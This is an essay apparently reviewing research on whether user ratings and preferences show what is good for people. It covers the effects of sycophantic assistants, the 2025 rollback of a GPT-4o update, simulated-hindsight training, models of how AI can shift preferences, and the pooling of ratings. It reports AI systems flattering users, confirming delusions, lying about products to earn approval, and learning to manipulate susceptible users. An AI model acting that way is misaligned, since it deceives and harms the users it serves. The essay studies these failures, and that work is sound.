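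The sycophantic assistant did best on most immediate measures. People felt more understood by it than by the other two, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But its users were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also came closer to treating the assistant and their friends and family as equally good sources of advice, though they did not spend less time with others.

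The difference in satisfaction is small and would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Ibrahim and colleagues listed the measure as exploratory before they began, so this result deserves less weight than one they had set out to test.

The paper's explanation for the effect on satisfaction is that the sycophantic assistant raised people's standard for feeling understood. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and differences in this gap accounted statistically for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This fits an earlier study in the same paper in which, after one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem.

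The participants approved of the conversations but were less content with the people around them. This evidence is more awkward for a defender of ratings because satisfaction with one's social life is also a rating, so the conflict doesn't depend on someone else's theory of what is good for the participants.

A defender could answer that people's friendships had not changed and that they were only judging them by a higher standard. That would matter to someone who thinks the value of a friendship lies in the friendship itself. It would reassure a hedonist less, because on that view people who enjoy their friends less are worse off even if the friends behave as before. But a hedonist would also have to count how much better people felt after each session with the assistant, and the study does not weigh this gain against the loss.

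### What people like about agreement

In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with each of the three assistants, in random order and without labels, and then choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

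These participants seem to have known what they were choosing. Unlike those who called a flattering AI objective, most of them wanted to feel understood and picked the assistant that best made them feel that way. Their choice is good evidence of which conversation they enjoyed, but poor evidence of the effects of three weeks of such conversations, which they had not experienced. A developer would also be wrong to treat the choice as a judgment of the advice's quality. Even so, 45.4% of people preferred one of the less agreeable assistants.

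Some users want agreement for reasons that deserve respect. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it. One user suggested bad ideas for a start-up and found that ChatGPT supported all of them. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and valued it as emotional support. A thumbs-up from them may reflect a real benefit.

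Users may also approve of an answer because it brings relief that does not last. Another user, who has health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT kept the anxiety going by supplying figures about illnesses when asked. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the forum posts cannot show how many users never do.

Users' ratings may not depend on whether the AI agrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's normal behaviour with its behaviour under three sets of instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully where appropriate. The two sycophantic versions had to support the user mildly or strongly. In a standard test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with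 one of the versions, and 198 others used one to improve two emails they had written.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions that left the user less confident | Average improvement in the emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

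People who discussed policy with the objective version were the least satisfied. They gave it 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary model, and rated it less respectful than any other version. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model, possibly because the ordinary model was already very agreeable. In one test it sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. Naveed and Fain could also have missed a small difference, since each study had about 50 people per version.

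The study did not find that anyone was worse off for using a more agreeable assistant. Its closest measure of benefit was the quality of the finished emails, which hardly varied, although the emails were easy to write and a language model graded them. The policy questions had no agreed answers, so users were not giving high ratings to false statements. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its readiness to agree, so users may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. In that case, a more tactful assistant could be both accurate and popular.

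Other evidence suggests that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. They then asked again, adding that the user preferred the opposite answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 5% to 56% of cases, and more capable models changed theirs less often.

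Jiang and colleagues treat every such change as sycophancy because, they argue, the user has supplied no relevant information. On the evidential view, the user's preference is relevant information. If someone asks whether it is good to study late at night and mentions that she prefers to, her preference is some evidence that it suits her, and a sensible adviser might change the answer. The models changed sides in 39% of cases about education but only 13% of those about health and 7% of those about the environment. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if some of the changes were reasonable, since a preference for smoking is little evidence that smoking is good for the smoker.

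### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. The four researchers, two of whom work at the company, define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation can create a risk of each:

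- An assistant can distort beliefs, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are spying on him.
- It can distort value judgments, for example by declaring a user's partner toxic and telling her to leave.
- It can distort actions, for example by writing every message a user sends to someone he is dating.

The researchers had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare. The most common was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

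They compared risk with approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across subjects, so the difference wasn't simply due to people rating talk about relationships more generously than talk about software.

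A defender of ratings can object that the measure captures the risk of harm rather than harm itself. A man who asks for help with every message may be shy and grateful, and Sharma and colleagues say that relying on someone else's judgment is not always disempowering. The classifier also has no direct access to a user's values. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. But a defender who accepts the evidential view should still accept the part of the definition about false beliefs.

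The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and here the pattern split:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a value judgment that was not really her own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against her own values | Well below average |

Users' low approval of bad scripts and bad moral advice comes partly from how the classifier identified these harms. It often recognised them by the user's regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message the AI had written. People who have just expressed regret to an assistant are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The low approval therefore shows how users rate scripts they have come to regret, not how they rate bad scripts in general.

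Users who adopted false beliefs reacted differently. Signs that a user had done so appeared in about 700 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%). In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to accept elaborate conspiracy theories and similar distortions, and some had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships as a result. Most still believed what the AI had confirmed, and some thanked it.

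### How far to rely on regret

Regret is an appealing signal because it comes from the user after the event. An assistant that learned from the man's regret about his harsh email would be correcting him by his own standards. But he can regret only what he recognises as a mistake, and the assistant can learn from his regret only if he tells it.

An expression of regret is strong evidence that a script was bad, but silence is only weak evidence that it was good. Suppose that users express regret in the same conversation 30% of the time after a bad script and 3% of the time after a good one. An expression of regret then multiplies the odds that the script was bad by 10, while silence lowers them by only about 28% (0.70 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.72).

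Users' regret may not help detect false beliefs at all. If people who wrongly think their neighbours are following them are no more likely than anyone else to regret the conversation, then whether a user expresses regret is not evidence about this harm. A company that ranked its problems by how often users regretted them would work on the scripts and neglect the delusions. To find the delusions, it would have to check what the assistant had told people against the facts, which does not require a theory of welfare.

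Regret can also be mistaken. A woman who sends a message ending a relationship may regret it that night and be relieved a year later. A man may think he should have phoned his sister, but he doesn't know how she would have taken the call. People also regret good decisions that turned out badly by chance. An assistant that learned to avoid regret above all else might steer users away from risks worth taking.

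### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its published rules. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

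OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good before its release. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users approved of it, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

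OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

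This is one case, reported by the company responsible. Because several changes went into the update at once, the report cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged the update by its own rules and its staff's judgment, and published no measure of how it affected people's lives. A defender of ratings could point out that OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it changed its mind, so users' reactions may have helped correct an error they had helped cause. Still, the episode shows that a company can collect approval from real users, interpret it correctly as approval, and release a model that it regrets within three days.

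### Asking for the rating after the outcome

One response is to collect ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice right after receiving it have to predict how things will turn out, and that the advice itself influences their prediction. A system trained on such ratings can score well by making people too optimistic. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes cruel, so the researchers simulate them before anyone gives a rating.

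Their main test is an online shop in which a chatbot can see the full details of three products and the customer cannot. Training works in five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. Another simulation works out what happens next, for instance that the new television cannot show 8K pictures.
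4. The customer compares two such episodes, knowing how both turned out, and picks the one with the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons with the usual methods.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model made by Meta, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were two smaller models from the same family. Each kind of advice required 11,000 comparisons.

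Liang and colleagues measured how well the customers actually did with a number they call true utility:

- buying nothing = 0
- buying a product that does not meet the requirement = −1
- buying a product that does = price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ price paid

If two televisions have 8K resolution, a customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying the one that costs €900 and 0.75 for buying the one that costs €1,200.

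In one of their examples, none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose the false claim leads a customer to believe there is a 95% chance that the television she buys will be worth 1 to her and a 5% chance that it will be worth −1. She expects a value of 0.9 and rates the chatbot accordingly. The honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so the immediate rating favors the lie. Once she learns that the television lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 to her and the honest answer is still worth 0.

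The experiments matched this calculation. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose, but their true utility fell until it was negative on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing. When training used hindsight, both rose. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Chatbots trained with hindsight only on shopping also answered general questions more truthfully, while those trained on immediate ratings answered them less truthfully than before. In a study with real people, the hindsight method left participants better off and more satisfied.

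This measure is the simplest in these studies and the hardest for a defender of ratings to reject. It compares what the customer got with what she asked for, and assumes only that paying less is better. But most of the customers were simulated, and buying a television differs from most decisions people discuss with an assistant, because anyone can check whether the product meets the requirement.

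Hindsight training also relies on ratings, but they come from someone who knows more about the consequences, which is a modest version of informed preference. It improves on real regret in one respect. A buyer who never plays an 8K film may never find out that the seller misled her, but a simulation can reveal it to the person giving the rating. Liang and colleagues tested one version in which the customer learns only part of what happened and another in which she learns everything. The full version aligned satisfaction with true utility.

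The method would be much harder to apply to the email, because the simulation would have to predict how the man's sister would respond to each draft. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone, as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot has claimed. But the errors would still lead it to give bad advice, such as recommending harsh emails because the simulation wrongly predicted that sisters soon forgive them.

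Developers would also have to decide how far ahead to simulate. The man might feel relieved that night, miserable a month later, and glad after five years that the argument about their mother had finally come into the open. He could rate the same advice differently each time, and developers would have to decide which of his later selves is the best judge of how his life has gone.

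## Preferences about other people and preferences shaped by circumstances

Suppose five years later the man is still glad he sent the harsh email, because the quarrel ended with his sister taking their mother in. By then he knows how things turned out and is no longer angry. But he may be glad for his mother's sake, while his own life is worse without a sister he can talk to. His preference is sincere and well informed, but it is weak evidence about his own welfare. The same can be true of a preference someone formed because she never had a chance of anything better.

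### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen attacked the assumption that people always choose what is best for themselves. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists the three motives he distinguished: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of people who learn that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes someone sick, her concern is a case of sympathy, and stopping the torture would also relieve her own distress. If she feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her concern is a case of commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

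Parents who give up a great deal for their children usually do it both for the children's happiness and because they enjoy helping. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says that the children's happiness is the main motive.

A mother might miss a concert to sit with her feverish son. The concert would have been worth 6 to her. Staying is worth 4 to her, because she is relieved to see him sleep, and 9 to him. If she cares about his evening as much as her own, she compares 13 with 6 and stays. An AI that took her choice as evidence of her own welfare would conclude that staying was worth more than 6 to her, when it was worth only 4. If she made such choices often, the AI might also wrongly conclude that she doesn't much like music.

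Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences could insist that staying was better for her simply because she preferred it. But then nobody could knowingly give up her own good for another person, and parents seem to do that all the time. Generous people would also fare badly under this view. Suppose an assistant has ten hours of cleaning help to divide between a tired woman and her equally tired brother, and she says she would rather he had them. If the assistant counts satisfying her wish as part of her welfare, it will give him all ten hours, record that both have done well, and do the same the next week.

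### Hostile preferences

Some people want others to do badly. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which some players are willing to make others worse off even when doing so also harms themselves. An AI that assumed these players were serving their own interests would infer that they gained more than they lost. They may have, since revenge can be enjoyable, and a hedonist has to count that enjoyment as good for the person who feels it. The best reason for leaving out hostile preferences is therefore moral.

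Harsanyi, a utilitarian, gave such a reason. He thought morality should aim at the greatest total welfare, but he wanted that total to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, our duties to other people come from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of his personality.

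The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians could manage without this rule, because in real life the victims' suffering would always outweigh their enemies' satisfaction. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) replies that this depends on how many enemies there are. Suppose that expelling a minority would lower each member's welfare by 1,000 units and raise each bigot's by 1 unit. With 1,001 bigots for every member of the minority, expulsion would count as an improvement. Discounting hostile preferences by 90% would only raise the number of bigots needed to 10,001, so the only way to rule out this result is to give those preferences no weight.

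### Dworkin on double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. He called a preference personal if it concerns a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it concerns what other people should get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would ignore all external preferences, including kind ones, because counting them makes a person's chances depend partly on how much other people like him.

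Suppose that Anna and Ben both want the last plot in a shared garden, and that the garden's manager adds up the strength of everyone's wishes:

| Whose wish | For Anna | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 10 | 9 |
| Ben's two friends | 0 | 6 |
| A neighbour who dislikes Anna | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 17 |

Anna wants the plot slightly more than Ben does, but she loses because he is more popular. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the total includes Ben's interest once through his own wish and again through his friends' wishes.

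H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the friends would undercount them, because their wishes are as real as anyone else's. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what it is supposed to prove, and Dworkin later said he had meant it only as a summary of his argument. His argument is that we add up people's preferences in order to treat everyone as an equal, and a preference that some people should get less because of who they are contradicts that purpose. Harsanyi eventually accepted Dworkin's conclusion and left even kind external preferences out of his social total, though he thought it sensible to include a person's wishes for her family in a measure of her own utility.

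In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that any argument for welfare programmes or charity must rely on external preferences. This seems wrong, because hungry people's own wish to eat is a personal preference and can justify feeding them. Dworkin's rule would exclude only the donors' wish to see them fed.

The rule determines whose wishes should decide who gets the plot, but not how the decision affects anyone's welfare. If Ben getting the plot would please his friends for an afternoon, that pleasure is a small part of their welfare, even if they feel strongly that he deserves it.

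### Acting on a preference without treating it as evidence

An AI that ignored every preference with a moral or altruistic source would be a poor assistant. Chang points out that a strict application of Dworkin's rule would exclude the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and would favour policies that make them recycle less. He proposes leaving out people's views about how others should live but respecting the moral views that guide their own lives.

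An assistant can take the same approach. If a woman asks it to give a tenth of her pay to famine relief, it should arrange the payment, because the money is hers. It should not infer that giving makes her better off and start suggesting donations to cheer her up. If she asks for help spreading lies about a former colleague, it should refuse. Her request can still be useful evidence about her welfare, because people who want revenge have often been hurt by someone.

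Telling these preferences apart in data is harder. One method is to compare choices that differ only in who benefits. If a woman will pay up to €30 for a taxi when she is alone and up to €70 when her small son is with her, roughly €40 of the second price seems to be for his sake. Part of that €40 may be for her own sake, though, since a bus ride with a tired child is unpleasant for the parent too. To separate sympathy from commitment, an assistant could ask whether she would still want something for another person if she never found out that it had happened. If she would, she does not want it for the good feeling. The weakness of this method is that people like to appear generous when answering such questions.

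Dworkin doubted that votes could be divided into personal and external parts, so he defended rights, such as free speech, that protect people whatever the majority wants. A fixed rule against helping users harm others works similarly, because an assistant can apply it without working out anyone's motives.

Developers face the same difficulty with ratings. A paid rater who marks down an answer telling a stranger how to leave her church is judging what the stranger should be told. Most paid ratings are judgments of this kind, so they are closer to Dworkin's external preferences than to personal ones. They may still be good judgments, but they have very little to do with the raters' own welfare.

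### Sour grapes

An adaptive preference is one that someone formed because better options were out of reach. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, if people lose wants they cannot satisfy.

Elster objected to only some of the preferences that circumstances influence. A woman who cannot afford to travel may deliberately set out to enjoy her own town, and Elster distinguished this planning from the fox's change of mind, which happens without the fox noticing. Elster also observed that people who plan this way tend to value what they have more highly, while the fox thinks less of what he lacks. Learning from experience is a third case, since someone who has tried both city and country life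 has a reason for her preference.

One way to test whether circumstances shaped a preference is to change the options. Suppose a girl whose family cannot pay for university says she would rather work in a shop. If she accepts a scholarship as soon as someone offers it, her earlier preference was mostly about the fees. If she spends a term at university and goes back to the shop, her preference is good evidence that the shop suits her.

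Sen thought that people who have been deprived for a long time, with no hope of improvement, learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on either desire or pleasure will make their lives look better than they are. He cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most neglected people in rural India. These were reports of health, not preferences, so they are as much a problem for those who rely on how people say they feel as for those who rely on what people want.

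In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand better conditions. Nussbaum concluded that preferences should be checked against a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, getting an education and taking part in politics. She wanted people to have these opportunities but be free not to use them. In her view, a woman may choose to fast, but she should have access to enough food even if she is willing to go hungry.

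### Whether discounting these preferences is disrespectful

Critics worry that discounting preferences shaped by circumstances gives well-off outsiders permission to ignore poor people. Uma Narayan wrote in 2002 about women in a Muslim community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore veils. They complained of the discomfort and limits on their movement, but valued the respectability veiling gave them. Narayan thought they were striking a bargain under constraints, as people everywhere do, and that an outsider who saw only brainwashing would miss their reasons.

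Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but draws different conclusions from it. She counts a preference as wrongly adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in bad conditions, and the person would probably change it after thinking it over in better conditions. Khader does not assume that such a person cannot think for herself. A woman who eats less so that her husband and sons can eat more may believe that she deserves less, but she may also love her sons or fear that her husband will throw her out. Each reason calls for a different kind of help, and only she can say which reasons are hers. Khader therefore wants aid workers to respond to the preference by talking with her, not by overruling her.

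The critics are right to warn that if outsiders may dismiss any contentment they do not share as adaptation, nothing the contented person says can count as evidence against the outsiders' view. For example, emergency staff could use this reasoning to dismiss the 92% of people with spinal injuries who were glad to be alive.

Reports from people who have adapted to hardship are still evidence of their welfare, but their complaints are more informative than their reports of contentment. Suppose 80% of people whose lives are going well say they are content, and so do 60% of people whose lives are going badly. A report of contentment then multiplies the odds that a life is going well by only 1.33. A complaint doubles the odds that a life is going badly, because 40% of people whose lives are going badly complain, compared with 20% of those whose lives are going well. An AI helping to distribute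 aid should therefore take complaints from people used to hardship very seriously, and should not give these people less because they ask for little. An assistant advising one of them can respect her choice among the options she has and tell her about others she may not know of.

### Carroll's model of changing preferences

An assistant can itself be one of the circumstances that shape a preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions to allow for this. In the usual model, a single reward function scores every action. In theirs, the person has a state of mind, θ, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ. The total for a series of actions is

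total = R_θ(first action) + R_θ(second action) + …

and the developer has to decide which θ does the scoring.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob scores each day without them at 10 and each day with them at −100. One day of exposure turns him into a believer, who scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he goes back to his ordinary state of mind. Over three days, the totals are:

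| What the AI does | Scored by Bob at the start | Scored each day by Bob as he is that day | Scored by Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Scoring each day by Bob's preferences on that day favours turning him into a believer, because two days at 100 outweigh the first day at −100. Scoring every day by his final preferences favours it even more, and would do so even if there were only one day. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to the first rule. They liken standard training on human ratings to the second, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

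Scoring outcomes by Bob's earlier preferences protects him here only because he starts out as an ordinary person. If he is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, the same rule requires the AI to keep him a believer and to convert him again if he changes his mind.

Following the earlier preference can also be self-defeating. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. An AI that follows this preference will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it and score each day at −10, but the AI will keep encouraging him because of a preference he no longer has.

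In a third example, Diana is tired and lying on the sofa with her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. The totals in the table are the same for both, so no rule that uses only these totals can give the answer they want in both cases. A developer also needs a normative assumption about which changes improve a person's judgment, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that separating wants from errors requires one.

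### Safer rules and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would judge the result at least as good as having no AI. This stops the AI from converting Bob, who objects in his ordinary state of mind, but it also stops the AI from nudging Diana, who objects when she is tired.

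Another rule scores actions by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This prevents the AI from raising its score just by making people easier to please, but it also gives the AI no credit for helping them improve beyond what they would have managed alone. Nobody can observe what those preferences would have been, either.

Developers could also have the AI plan only a short way ahead. In Bob's case, converting him produces a net gain under the day-by-day rule only from the third day, so an AI that planned for two days would not convert him. But planning less far ahead can encourage other kinds of influence. An AI that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though it makes users trust later recommendations less.

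These examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also depend on comparing how strongly two different selves feel. If the converted Bob scored his days with conspiracy theories at 5 instead of 100, the day-by-day rule would never favour converting him, however long the AI planned ahead.

### Experiments on AI influence

Training on feedback can produce this kind of influence without anyone intending it. In a 2025 paper, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others normally.

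Experiments show that an AI can change what people say they prefer. Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. The assistant was either neutral, secretly instructed to steer people towards a worse option, or given the same aim along with a set of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Moved towards a harmful option, financial decisions | Moved towards a harmful option, emotional decisions |
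|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The tactics added nothing, which suggests that the model could manipulate people without them. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers had told the assistants to manipulate people, so the results do not show what ordinary assistants do.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with language models, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained a month later. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. This can help people form informed preferences, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Most political opinions are also preferences about other people, so an AI that changes a user's political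 opinions affects other people too.

An AI can influence people without having a conversation with them. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of issues such as the death penalty. The participants' opinions moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to wanting. In month-long trials with about 3,500 people, they varied how strongly an AI sought a personal relationship with its users. They found signs that users' wish to keep talking to such an AI persisted or grew, but no clear benefit to their mental health or social lives. A developer who took the growing wish as evidence of welfare would have concluded that the AI was increasingly good for its users. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers similar evidence,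 since three weeks with an agreeable assistant seemed to raise people's standard for feeling understood.

An AI can also influence people in the direction that most people would choose for Bob. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This differs from converting Bob because the AI gave people mostly accurate reasons, which they could check for themselves.

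### Asking people how they want to change

Carroll and colleagues point out that their model has no direct way to represent a person's preference about being influenced, and suggest adding one. Diana could tell her trainer on a Sunday, when she is rested, to nudge her on weekday evenings even if she grumbles. The man with the email did something similar when he asked his assistant to stop him from writing in anger. Such an instruction is better evidence than gratitude afterwards, because the person gives it before the influence can shape what they want.

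It works less well for someone who has already changed. A believer in conspiracy theories may sincerely ask his assistant never to show him evidence against them. The assistant can leave the subject alone unless he raises it, but if he asks whether one of them is true, it should tell him what the evidence shows.

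## How to weigh people whose preferences differ

A developer may train an AI assistant on ratings from two of its users, a man who believes in conspiracy theories and his sceptical neighbour. Economists call combining several people's preferences into one ranking or score "aggregation". What the result shows about anyone's welfare depends on why the people disagree.

### Three kinds of disagreement

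If one woman enjoys dark roast coffee and another enjoys light, each preference can be good evidence about the person who holds it, so an assistant ordering for both has no reason to average them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half of all users get 1 unit of welfare from response A and none from response B, and the other half get the reverse. A system that treats everyone alike produces an average welfare of 0.5 however it chooses between the responses, while a system that gives each group its favourite produces an average of 1.

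The women may also disagree about how warm the office should be, and then they can't both get what they want. If each is a good judge of her own comfort, any setting will leave at least one of them less comfortable than she could be, but we can't tell from their disagreement which of them would mind more.

Two people may both want to get home quickly but disagree about whether the bus or the train is faster tonight. Their interests are the same, so if one prefers the bus, that shows only what that person believes about the traffic. The assistant should check the departure times and tell them both. If a hundred commuters disagreed, the majority might well be right, provided they judged independently and better than chance, but the timetable would still be better evidence.

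Comparisons of AI responses mix these disagreements without labels. Edelman and colleagues give the example of one group that ranks free speech above content moderation and another that does the reverse. Each side has reasons that the other could try to answer, but a system that records only the rankings will treat the dispute as a difference in taste.

### What pooled ratings favour

Suppose a town is deciding when to open its weekly market, and the council consults an AI trained on residents' answers. For 60% of residents, opening at 5 a.m. (X) would be 1 unit of welfare better than opening at 8 a.m. (Y). The other 40% live near the square and would be 10 units worse off with the earlier opening, because the noise would wake them. Every resident picks the option that is better for her.

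A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula will choose scores that reproduce the 60% vote for X:

score of X − score of Y = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

It therefore favours the early opening. But the average change in welfare from opening early is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

The score would be the same if the people near the square lost 1,000 units each. Collecting more answers would not help, because the model already fits the votes perfectly.

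The reward model can do better when residents choose less reliably. If they follow the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, those who gain 1 unit from X choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 units almost never choose it by mistake. X then gets 44% of the votes, and the reward model scores Y higher. People make more mistakes when little is at stake, so how often they make them indicates how much they care.

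This information is limited. In a similar example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people gain 1 unit from X, so X gets at least 51% of the votes however much the other 30% lose.

They also prove, for a simplified kind of data, that standard training gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable. If p is the chance that a person picks the first of two responses, her weight is the average of p × (1 − p) over all the pairs she might see. Someone with a 60% chance of picking one response over the other in every pair has a weight of 0.24, and someone with a 99% chance has a weight of about 0.01. Each unit of the second person's preferences therefore counts about 1/24 as much as the first person's.

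### Why standard training amounts to a Borda count

Residents' addresses explain their votes about the market, but the reward model never receives the addresses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. It includes who the raters are, how much they earn, and passing moods, such as the man's anger when he chose between two emails to his sister.

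Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context is hidden, a reward model trained on enough comparisons of every pair of options ranks them by Borda count, a voting score. Here, an option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

For example, an assistant could respond to a student's failed exam with blunt advice, tactful advice or a refusal to discuss it. Suppose 60% of users rank blunt advice first, tactful advice second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank tactful advice first, the refusal second and blunt advice last.

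| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to tactful | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
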